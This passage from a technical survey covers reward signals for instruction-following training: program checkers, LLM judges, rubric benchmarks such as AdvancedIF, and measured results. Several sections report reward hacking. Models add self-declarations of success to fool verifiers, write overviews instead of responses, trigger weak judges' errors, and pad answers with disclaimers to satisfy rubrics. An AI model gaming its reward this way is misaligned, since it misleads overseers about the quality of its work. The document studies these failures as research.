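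Letting QwQ grade everything lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points, which could also be due to chance. A judge that reasons step by step seems to count well enough for its grades to be used in training, even though judges often miscount. Rewards rose fastest during training when the judge graded alone. Peng and colleagues suspect this is because a judge is easier to satisfy or fool than a program.

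### A smaller judge

Grading one batch with QwQ took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, which was 80% of each training step's time. The team therefore collected about 130,000 of QwQ's step-by-step verdicts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model, IF-Verifier-7B, to imitate them. This judge grades a batch in 120 seconds on one GPU, using a twelfth of the GPU time.

| Judge for the soft constraints | IFEval | SysBench | FollowBench | CFBench |
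|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.7 | 68.6 | 72 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 49.5 | 68.8 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without the extra training | 77.1 | 42.7 | 62.0 | 72 |

The trained small judge matched QwQ on FollowBench but scored four or five points lower on IFEval and SysBench. The untrained small judge brought no gain on FollowBench, where the model had started at 62.0. It also gave higher rewards than the other judges at the start of training, which is consistent with passing too many responses.

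All three runs used the same programs, but their IFEval scores differ by more than seven points. One possible reason is that the judge's verdict makes up half the reward, so its errors obscure the signal from the programs. Another is that the judge may have graded many of the format constraints, which IFEval also tests. Using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge produced an IFEval score of only 76.9, even though it is more than twice as large as QwQ. Unlike QwQ, it doesn't reason at length. VerIF has the judge give one verdict on all the soft constraints together, which the team thinks requires step-by-step reasoning.

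*Instructions are all you need* (2025) also uses programs to check hard constraints, but for soft ones it replaces the large judge with a small classifier trained without human labels. For each training example, a model answers an instruction once with a constraint and once without it, and the first answer is labeled as following the constraint better. These labels agreed well with human judgments, although a model sometimes ignores a constraint it was given or satisfies one it wasn't.

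### Checklists scored twice

VerIF sends each constraint to either a program or the judge. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes RLCF (reinforcement learning from checklist feedback), which sends some requirements to both.

RLCF starts with 130,000 real requests from WildChat. Four small models of different sizes answer each request, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct uses the answers to list ways a response could fail. It then turns these into yes-or-no questions and gives each a weight from 0 to 100. In early runs, the model in training sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response. The researchers considered this reward hacking, so they added a question to every checklist about whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context.

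Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then scores each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does so 25 times, and the method takes the mean, *a*. If the model is highly confident that code can settle the question exactly, it also writes a program, whose verdict *p* is 0 or 100. The score for question *j* and the total for the response are

$$s_j=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}(a_j+p_j) & \text{if there is a program}\\ a_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

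where *w* is the weight. This seems to let a bad judge dilute a good program, but the method uses the scores only to rank two responses to the same request. If one response passes the program and the other fails, the first scores at least 50 on that question and the second at most 50, whatever the judge thinks. The program settles the order on that question, and the judge decides only when both pass or both fail. Other questions on the list can still outweigh it.

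The method keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question and trains on them with DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench and from 71.4 to 75.3 on FollowBench's all-or-nothing score. On IFEval, its loose score rose from 75.0 to 77.3, but its strict score barely changed (72.5 to 72.6). Training on the same judge's overall ratings, without a checklist, lowered all of these scores. Two preference models raised InFoBench scores but lowered FollowBench scores, even though they picked the better response more reliably than RLCF on most parts of a standard test of graders.

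The researchers also trained with each signal alone. These are all-or-nothing scores on four of FollowBench's categories:

| Reward | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| Programs only | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 | 73.6 |
| Judge only | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
| Both | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

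The combination has the best average, but only because of content constraints. On format, where programs ought to help most, the judge alone did better than the combination. Each category has only 110 to 150 instructions, so the seven-point lead on content amounts to nine answers, and the pattern could easily change in a second run. Programs didn't help when training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, where the full method scored 51.7 on FollowBench and the version without programs scored 55.3.

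Grading the data with 25 scores per question took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Five scores per question took 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for content and situation constraints.

### From countable constraints to judged ones

VerIF's ablation suggests that practice on word limits doesn't also teach a model to keep to a tone, but other experiments had more encouraging results. If such practice did carry over, developers could train with programs alone and avoid the cost and errors of a judge.

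The earliest of them, AutoIF, comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write both the constraints and their checkers:

1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, and the model writes variations.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several checkers and several test cases. A checker survives if it runs and gets more than half the test cases right, and a test case survives if more than half the checkers agree with it.
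3. The model translates each checker back into an instruction. If the result contradicts the original, the pair goes.
4. The team attaches the surviving instructions to real user requests, and the model answers them. It also rates how well each instruction suits its request, which removes cases such as a news article in two words.
5. Responses that pass more than half the checkers become good examples, and those that pass none become bad ones for DPO.

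These filters can let through a checker that gets four in ten test cases wrong, and if the model misreads an instruction, it may put the same mistake in both the checker and the tests. But removing all the filters lowered the final scores by only two to four points.

After training on data it had generated itself, Qwen2-72B-Instruct rose from 62.9 to 67.5 on FollowBench's per-constraint score, and Llama 3 70B Instruct rose from 60.9 to 66.5. The gains on IFEval's per-constraint score were smaller, at 1.7 and 2.5 points, even though IFEval tests the kind of constraint that AutoIF trains models on. This is probably partly because both models already scored above 84% there.

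Another of the paper's experiments is less favourable. When GPT-4 rather than Qwen2-72B generated the training data for Qwen2-7B, the gain on IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, grew from 3.0 points to 15.9, but the gain on the broader FollowBench fell from 4.3 points to 3.4.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses only programs to select training examples, but builds the pairs differently. It takes an instruction with a checkable constraint, such as "at least five bullet points", and changes the constraint to "between three and seven". A response with nine bullet points satisfies only the original constraint, one with four satisfies only the new one, and one with six satisfies both. In training, the response with nine is the good example for the first instruction and the bad example for the second. The model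 can't succeed by learning that one response is generally better, because the better response depends on the constraint. Other changes make a constraint stricter, looser or incompatible with the original.

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote a separate program for each constraint, and each program had to get at least five of six test cases right. After DPO on 12,000 pairs made from Ai2's training constraints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 50.9 to 57.5 on FollowBench's all-or-nothing score. When trained instead on ordinary pairs of passing and failing responses, it fell to 46.2. DeepSeek wrote the passing responses in those pairs and Qwen wrote the failing ones, so Qwen may have learned to imitate DeepSeek's style instead of attending to the constraint.

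DeepSeek also wrote responses for the new method, so part of that gain could come from imitating a stronger model. When the model being trained wrote all the responses itself, the gain on FollowBench shrank to about two points.

The table shows the results of training in which only programs supplied the signal. The run shown here did not use RLCF's judge.

| Training signal | Model | Judged benchmark | Before | After |
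|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF (Dong and colleagues) | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | FollowBench, per constraint | 62.9 | 67.5 |
| AutoIF | Llama 3 70B Instruct | FollowBench, per constraint | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| Changed constraints (Li and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench, all-or-nothing | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Changed constraints | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | FollowBench, all-or-nothing | 51.5 | 57.2 |
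| Ordinary pairs | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench, all-or-nothing | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| RLCF, programs only | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench, all-or-nothing | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| VerIF, programs only | Tulu 3 8B, supervised | CFBench, all-or-nothing | 63 | 59 |

Only the changes within a row are comparable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 50.9 in one study and 71.4 in another on nominally the same score, partly because the studies used different judges.

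The gains are also weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because a program could check many of FollowBench's constraints. A model that has learned to count words will score higher on those even if it understands tone no better. Only the checklist study breaks down its result by category. With programs alone, style rose from 87.3 to 90.7, or five more successful answers out of 150, and content fell by one answer. There may be some transfer to style, but the evidence is weak.

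The successful runs all used DPO. Programs alone failed to improve judged scores in VerIF's GRPO run and mostly failed in the 2026 retraining with IF-RLVR. The training algorithm may explain the difference. DPO learns from responses that a model wrote before that round of training, most of them sensible attempts at the task, while GRPO keeps sampling from the changing model and reinforces any response that passes, including replies like "config". But no study has compared DPO and GRPO on the same judged benchmark with the same programs, and the ordinary pairs in the table show that DPO can also do harm.

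Li and colleagues' comparison of graders offers a hint about which errors matter in this kind of training. On 108 responses to IFEval prompts, 27 of which broke a constraint, they compared three methods with IFEval's own checkers:

| Grader | Violations passed | Compliant responses failed | IFEval after training on its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program per constraint | 0 of 27 | 15 of 81 | 85.4 |
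| One program for the whole instruction | 0 of 27 | 34 of 81 | 84.0 |
| Judge | 4 of 27 | 29 of 81 | 80.8 |

The single program wrongly failed more responses than the judge did, but training with it produced a better model. That would make sense if false passes harm training more than false fails do, though the three-point gap on 108 prompts could be due to chance.

### Reasoning about instructions

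*Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a mixed reward, but to teach models to think about an instruction before answering. Simply asking a model to reason made it follow instructions less well, because it tended to paraphrase the instruction and then answer. The paper's method, RAIF, gives 2 points for meeting every constraint, partial credit for meeting some, and −2 for meeting none. It adds 1 point if the reasoning and the answer are between the right tags and subtracts 1 if they aren't. Programs check words, numbers and formats, and a judge grades meaning and style. The method skips a prompt if every response written with reasoning scores worse than the responses written without it. The model also imitates a stronger model's answers to keep its writing coherent.

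With this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 40.0 to 59.8 on FollowBench and from 36.0 to 53.7 on CFBench, while its IFEval score stayed at about 45. Imitation alone had already raised it to 56.5 on FollowBench and 48.0 on CFBench, so the reward accounts for the smaller part of the gain. The 7B version hardly changed on FollowBench (75.0 to 75.3) and fell by about three points on both IFEval and InFoBench.

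Because a judge supplies part of the reward, RAIF can't show transfer from checkable constraints, but one of its ablations comes close. The researchers trained the 7B model on maths problems alone, without any complex instructions. Its average over seven instruction-following benchmarks, when it reasoned first, rose from 68.3 to 72.1. The original model had scored 72.6 without reasoning, so the maths training only recovered most of the loss that reasoning had caused.

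### What released models use

Developers of released models have used both kinds of signal, though not always together as in VerIF. Dong and colleagues state that Alibaba used AutoIF in its open Qwen2-Instruct models, an early example of model-written checkers in a released product.

Nvidia published the reinforcement learning data for its Llama-Nemotron models. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which reuses this data, describes 56,339 instruction-following prompts whose constraints all belong to IFEval's 25 types.

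*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using different rewards for different tasks. Programs supply the reward for instruction following, logic and code. For tasks without a verifiable answer, a reasoning model estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response. It also lowers the score of overlong responses, which the team found effective at controlling length. The report lists instruction following among the tasks rewarded by programs, although a constraint on tone would need the reasoning model.

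*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models, is closer to VerIF. Its reward system checks format and style with both rules and a model's judgement, and a separate reward model scores the final answer for fluency and compliance with the instruction. The team warns that a coarse or incomplete reward leads a model to take shortcuts. It recommends testing each part of the reward code on the kind of output the model produces and refining the code as errors turn up.

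## AdvancedIF: expert rubrics as benchmark and reward

Experts wrote every prompt and criterion in the *AdvancedIF* benchmark (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), whereas language models wrote most of the constraints in VerIF's training data. Meta released the benchmark in November 2025. It extends InFoBench's grading method, which uses separate yes-or-no questions, to long conversations and system prompts. The paper also introduces RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), a training method that turns rubrics into a reward.

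### The conversations and their rubrics

| Part | Conversations | Criteria each | Turns each | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex requests | 402 | 7.4 | 1 | Six or more instructions in one message |
| Carried context | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 | Instructions and details from earlier turns |
| System prompts | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 | A developer's standing rules, for example on tone, length or safety |

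The experts came from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data. For the longer conversations, an expert chatted with a language model, then wrote a final message and up to 20 criteria for the answer. Other people reviewed the criteria. Only the final answer is graded, so a model being tested continues a conversation in which another model wrote the earlier answers. This is slightly awkward for the prompts that test whether a model stays consistent with its own previous statements.

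One of the paper's rubrics, from the data used to train a judge, is for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. In shortened form, it asks:

1. Does the response recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks?
2. Is each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header?
3. Do one to three short paragraphs follow each header?
4. Are the hikes in order of average time, shortest first?
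5. Does each section end with the time?
6. Do the times follow the pattern "Xhrs Xmins"?
7. Have other trails replaced the Bell Mountain Wilderness Loop and Devil's Den Trail from the previous turn?

A programmer could write code to check several of these questions. For instance, times in a fixed format are easy to sort. But the code would be useful in few other conversations, and neither IFEval's 25 checkers nor IFBench's 58 include anything like the seventh question. Searching for the two trail names would not answer that question, because a response could delete both sections without adding new ones. The first question requires knowing where each trail is. Even the second is awkward to check, because standard Markdown has no syntax for underlining.

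An expert graded one response to this request and passed it on everything except the headers, which were only bold, so its all-or-nothing score is zero.

The rubric has no criterion for whether the hiking times are correct. He et al. wanted to isolate instruction following, so they avoided prompts that also tested skills such as factual accuracy. A high score on AdvancedIF is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are true.

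### The judge and the launch scores

The judge is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Its prompt contains the whole conversation, the response and the full rubric, whereas InFoBench's judge did not see the original instructions. o3-mini answers each rubric question and then gives an overall YES or NO, which could contradict its separate answers. A program could avoid this by computing the overall verdict from those answers.

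A response passes only if it meets every criterion. The overall score is the average of the three parts, each with equal weight.

| Model | Complex requests | Carried context | System prompts | Average | Average with minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 67.1% | 59.5% | 68.4% | 60.9% |
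| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% | 58.2% |

System prompts have the most criteria, which partly explains their low scores. Carried context has the fewest criteria but still produced lower scores than complex requests, so keeping track of a conversation seems to be harder.

GPT-5's score of 86.9% also limits how often the judge, o3-mini, can have wrongly failed criteria that GPT-5 met. If the judge's errors are independent, a false-fail rate above about 2% would have kept even a perfect model below that score. GPT-5's result sets no similar limit on false passes, which raise scores.

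The experts kept a prompt only if a model's final answer broke an instruction, so the benchmark leaves out prompts that this model handled well. GPT-5's 13% failure rate on complex requests is therefore not an estimate of how often it fails ordinary ones. The selection can also affect the ranking, because a model that shares the first model's weaknesses will score lower than an equally good model with different weaknesses.

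Not every selected prompt is hard. A prompt could enter the benchmark because of one unlucky answer from a model that follows the instruction nine times out of ten. Ambiguous prompts may also be overrepresented, since an answer based on a different reading from the prompt author's looks like a failure.

### Scores from 2026

Several training studies from 2026 use AdvancedIF to test smaller open models. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports both kinds of score on the complex requests, before and after IF-RLVR, which uses only programs as the reward:

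| Model | All-or-nothing, before | After | Per-criterion, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.1% | 12.4% | 56.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | 23.9% | 23.6% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.0% | 70.1% | 66.3% |

Before training, Qwen3-4B met 70% of the criteria and met all of them on 31% of the prompts. If its failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 7%, so they must have been concentrated in some of the responses. Vasileva found almost no such concentration in a test with program-checked constraints. With expert rubrics, failures can cluster because some prompts are harder than others and because the criteria often depend on one another. For example, a list of hikes without times would fail three of the seven Ozarks questions.

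*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents a closely related benchmark with more recent results for frontier models. It has 75 prompts written by experts at Surge AI, with about 21 criteria each, and uses the same all-or-nothing scoring. In June 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. These scores are not comparable with AdvancedIF's, because each response must satisfy nearly three times as many criteria as a response to a complex request in AdvancedIF.

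### Training a rubric writer and a verifier

Experts can't write a rubric for every prompt in a large training set, so RIFL trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. Both of these models, and the model RIFL is meant to improve, start from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta.

1. **The rubric generator** learns to imitate thousands of rubrics by Surge's experts.
2. **The verifier** is a judge that learns from experts' yes-or-no verdicts and their reasons. It first imitates them on about 5,000 prompts. It then goes through reinforcement learning on about 14,000, with a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that match the experts'.
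3. **The model being improved** answers prompts by Surge's writers, with rubrics from the generator. It earns 1 if the verifier passes every criterion and 0 otherwise, less a KL penalty.

The verifier's own training is a case of RLVR, because a program can compare each verdict with the stored human one.

The generator reached an F1 score of 0.790 against expert rubrics it had not trained on, up from 0.639 before training. If an expert lists seven criteria and the generator writes eight, six of which match, the F1 score is 12/15, or 0.80. One of the expert's criteria then goes ungraded, and two of the generator's are not on the expert's list. A language model decided which criteria matched, so the score depends partly on that model.

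| Judge | F1 against experts' verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After imitation | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini | 0.723 |

After training, the verifier matched o3-mini, but both still disagree with experts fairly often. If these scores measure how well a judge finds violations, they are close to the 0.744 that new human annotators reached in *IF-RewardBench*. Some of the remaining disagreement may then reflect unclear criteria rather than poor judging.

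Other researchers can run the benchmark but can't easily reproduce the training, because Meta has kept the generator, the verifier and the reinforcement learning code closed (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026, *LIFT*).

### Results for Llama 4 Maverick

| Test | Before | After RIFL |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, complex requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| AdvancedIF, carried context | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
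| AdvancedIF, average | 51.4 | 58.1 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations, judged) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval (average of strict and loose) | 89.9 | 90.0 |

The 6.7-point gain on AdvancedIF is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. It also appeared under a different judge, since o3-mini graded the test and RIFL's own verifier supplied the training reward. The two judges could still share weaknesses, and He and colleagues did not have people grade the final responses. Surge wrote the prompts for both training and testing, so the gain is on prompts similar to those used in training.

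The evidence from other tests is weaker. MultiChallenge has 273 prompts, so the 2.9-point gain amounts to about eight more successful answers and could be due to chance.

### Full marks or partial credit

He and colleagues compared three rewards. The fractional reward is the share of criteria met, and the hybrid is the average of the fractional and all-or-nothing rewards. These are the AdvancedIF scores as the paper prints them:

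| Reward | Complex requests | Carried context | System prompts | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The hybrid row contains an error, because its three scores average 52.8, not the printed 55.7. The score for complex requests is also 55.7, so someone may have copied it into the average column by mistake. If so, the hybrid did worst of the three, and the paper is wrong to place it in the middle. Alternatively, the average is right and the score for complex requests should be about 64.3.

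The fractional row may also contain a misprint. It has the highest score for carried context in the table, but its score for complex requests is 11 points below the untrained model's. In every other result in the paper, complex requests have the highest score of the three parts. Swapping the row's first two numbers would restore that order without changing the average.

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average under any of these readings. He et al. suggest that it pushes the model to satisfy the whole rubric, which is also what the benchmark measures, and that partial credit lets more of the verifier's errors into the reward. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't distinguish between them.

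Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with reasoning enabled, on about 900 single-turn requests with expert rubrics. According to Surge AI's account of the experiment, the reward gave partial credit, equal to the fraction of criteria met. The model gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, although none of the training prompts were conversations.

The two results are compatible if the best reward depends on how often the model already succeeds. Before training, Maverick met every criterion on about half of AdvancedIF, so all-or-nothing rewards would often differ between its responses to a prompt. Mehta and colleagues' prompts have a median of 19 criteria, and a 4B model would rarely meet all of them. With all-or-nothing rewards, every response in most groups would then score zero, and GRPO learns nothing from such groups. In another Surge experiment, on tasks for AI agents,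 switching from pass-or-fail to per-criterion rewards raised the share of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

Surge describes its 8.4-point gain as comparable to RIFL's 6.7-point gain and says it used far less data, though it acknowledges that the models and methods differ. Surge sells expert rubrics and helped Meta build AdvancedIF, so its result is not a fully independent test of its training data.

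### Does judged training help with countable constraints?

Maverick's IFEval score is weak evidence of whether training with a judge improves performance on constraints that programs check, because the model started at 89.9 and had little room to improve.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a small experiment that started from a weaker model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They split AdvancedIF's 402 complex requests into 321 for training and 81 for validation. Gemini-3-Flash was the judge and cost about $12 for the whole run. Autorubric, which is open-source software for grading with rubrics, sends each criterion to the judge separately, and the reward gave partial credit.

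On the 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 after 25 training steps, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. The responses became a third shorter, so longer answers don't explain the gain. The score then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Rao and Callison-Burch picked step 25 because it had the highest of ten scores on these same prompts, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new prompts.

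They also generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance, and perfect responses rose only from 25 to 26. On IFEval, the trained model did at least as well as before in eight of the nine groups of constraints. Punctuation improved most, by 4.5 points. The overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), so the experiment is at most weak evidence that judged training carries over to IFEval.

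Two other studies compare judges with programs more directly. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B Qwen model with three rewards. One came from programs, following AutoIF, and another from a judge with rubrics for ordinary requests. For the third, they first rewrote vague requests as specific scenarios so that the rubric could list what a good answer contains. Goldstein and colleagues trained a 7B model to write documents in which most constraints apply to a single section. Programs checked some of the constraints and a judge checked others, including what each section had to cover. For comparison, they trained the same model on Ai2's program-checked constraints.

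| Study | Source of the reward | IFEval, before and after | AdvancedIF, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Judge | 89.9 → 90.0 | 51.4 → 58.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Judge, ordinary requests | 84.0 → 80.4 | 82.2 → 81.2 |
| Same | Judge, rewritten requests | 84.0 → 82.3 | 82.2 → 84.2 |
| Same | Programs | 84.0 → 89.4 | 82.2 → 81.7 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Judge and programs | 71.2 → 72.3 | 39.2 → 40.1 |
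| Same | Programs | 71.2 → 76.4 | 39.2 → 37.4 |

The AdvancedIF scores are not comparable between studies, partly because *QUBRIC* reports per-criterion scores. Within each study, training with programmatic checks added about five points on IFEval and nothing on AdvancedIF. Training with a judge left IFEval scores about the same at best and may have lowered them. The drop from 84.0 to 80.4 is about 19 of IFEval's 541 prompts. Most of the changes on AdvancedIF are within two points and could be chance, but the results don't suggest that either kind of training can replace the other.

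The *QUBRIC* paper interprets its lower IFEval scores as a trade-off between strict formatting and answer quality. Its results on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses to difficult prompts, fit that view. The score fell from 71.0 to 63.8 with programs as the reward, and rose to 76.5 with a judge as the reward and rewritten requests.

### Responses that declare their own success

Early in RIFL's development, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. These remarks sometimes led the verifier to give a high reward that the response had not earned. In Vasileva's audits, by contrast, similar notes made a checker fail compliant essays.

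He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluation, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, a response that fails either criterion receives none.

The paper illustrates the effect with a request for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. Without the extra criteria, the trained model followed every joke with a note on which instructions it met, then announced a revision and repeated the whole set until the text broke off. With the criteria, it wrote five jokes and stopped, although all five involved fruit or vegetables instead of about half.

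The paper reports that the two criteria solved the problem. It supports this with examples but doesn't give the rate of self-praise before and after adding the criteria. Later studies have systematically measured how models exploit rubrics.

Training the verifier also helped. Another prompt asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation marks. With untrained Maverick as the judge, the model wrote an invitation followed by a stated total of five exclamation marks, then kept rewriting it to fix the count. With the trained verifier, it produced a single tidy invitation, but it contained ten exclamation marks. VerIF would have given that constraint to a program, which could have counted the marks.

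## How models exploit rubric-based rewards

Models can also earn undeserved reward from a judge in ways other than self-praise. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a training-data company, tracked undeserved reward throughout training. Their prompts are medical and scientific questions, so the study is relevant to instruction following only because it uses a similar grading method. The reward is the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge marks as met.

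### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of the two fields. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the model's responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics, but these grades did not affect the reward.

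The rubrics mostly list facts that a good answer should contain but that the user's question does not mention. This limits the analogy, because people who want a word limit usually ask for one. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 out of 1 when the prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it did not. Training with the weak judge never raised the model's score without the rubric above 0.38.

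The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's latest apparent progress is false. It is the share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge passes now but failed 25 steps earlier that all three panel members reject. Suppose the judge newly passes ten criteria of equal weight, and the panel unanimously rejects four, splits on one and accepts five. The rate is then 40%. The split decision doesn't count as exploitation, which makes the measure conservative.

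| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

The strong judge's rates showed no upward trend. They are higher than its 92% agreement with the panel might suggest because they are shares of its passes, while agreement is a share of all its verdicts. If a judge passes 30 of 100 criteria and five of those passes are wrong, those errors are 5% of its verdicts but 17% of its passes.

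The increase under the weak judge is more informative than the starting level. A model's answers vary between checkpoints, so an inaccurate judge would newly pass some criteria by mistake even if the model had learned nothing. The weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off, so false credit was accumulating, and the rate did not rise only because real improvements became rarer. The rate rose by a similar amount in medical runs with 14B and 32B models.

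On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model scored lower when trained with the weak judge than with the strong one. With the weak judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel's verdicts are a less reliable standard for evaluating the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When medical and scientific experts graded a separate set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B matched their verdicts about as well as the panel members did, while GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

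### Three kinds of judge error

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The examples below apply the three types to instruction following.

| Error | Share | Instruction-following example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Each dish needs a name and a price. The menu gives only names, but the judge passes it. |
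| The judge infers content that the response doesn't state | 34.6% | An email must state that the meeting has moved to Tuesday. It says only "See you Tuesday", and the judge fills in the rest. |
| The judge accepts a loose match on topic | 29.4% | The last paragraph must argue against a plan. It merely discusses the plan, but the judge passes it. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Both judges made the first type of error even though the grading prompt told them to fail a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting compound criteria, as InFoBench's experts did, would address that type more directly, but it would not help with the other two, which can occur on a criterion with a single requirement.

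Choosing a judge by its overall accuracy is also unreliable. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges. On difficult medical questions, two of the judges, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B, agreed with frontier models about equally well (F1 scores of about 0.76). Training with Gemma produced some of the best results, but training with Qwen3-8B left the model worse than before. The model may have learned to trigger Qwen3-8B's errors.

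Gemma cost $0.45 to grade 1,000 tasks, against $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, and models trained with Gemma as the judge scored within about one point of the best on average. A cheap judge can therefore work well. But the frontier models that graded the final responses also used rubrics, so this experiment couldn't detect faults the rubrics didn't cover.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad response when no criterion covers what is wrong with it. A more accurate judge can't close this gap in the rubric. Models exploited the same kind of gap when they satisfied IF-RLVR's programs with keyword lists. Regrading with the same rubric and a better judge can reveal judge errors, while grading without the rubric can reveal gaps.

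Mahmoud and colleagues made the second comparison on 500 medical prompts, using the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. They also rated five qualities and the response overall from 1 to 7:

| Rating without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
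|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubric-free judges preferred the original model partly because their grading prompt favoured short responses. It listed conciseness as one of five qualities and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. But the loss of factual correctness would matter to almost any user.

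Longer answers scored higher because the rubrics mostly rewarded added content. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the penalising criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

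Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria also contained more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. This suggests that the number of false claims rose mainly because the responses contained more claims. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting.

### Letting easy criteria pay for a missed one

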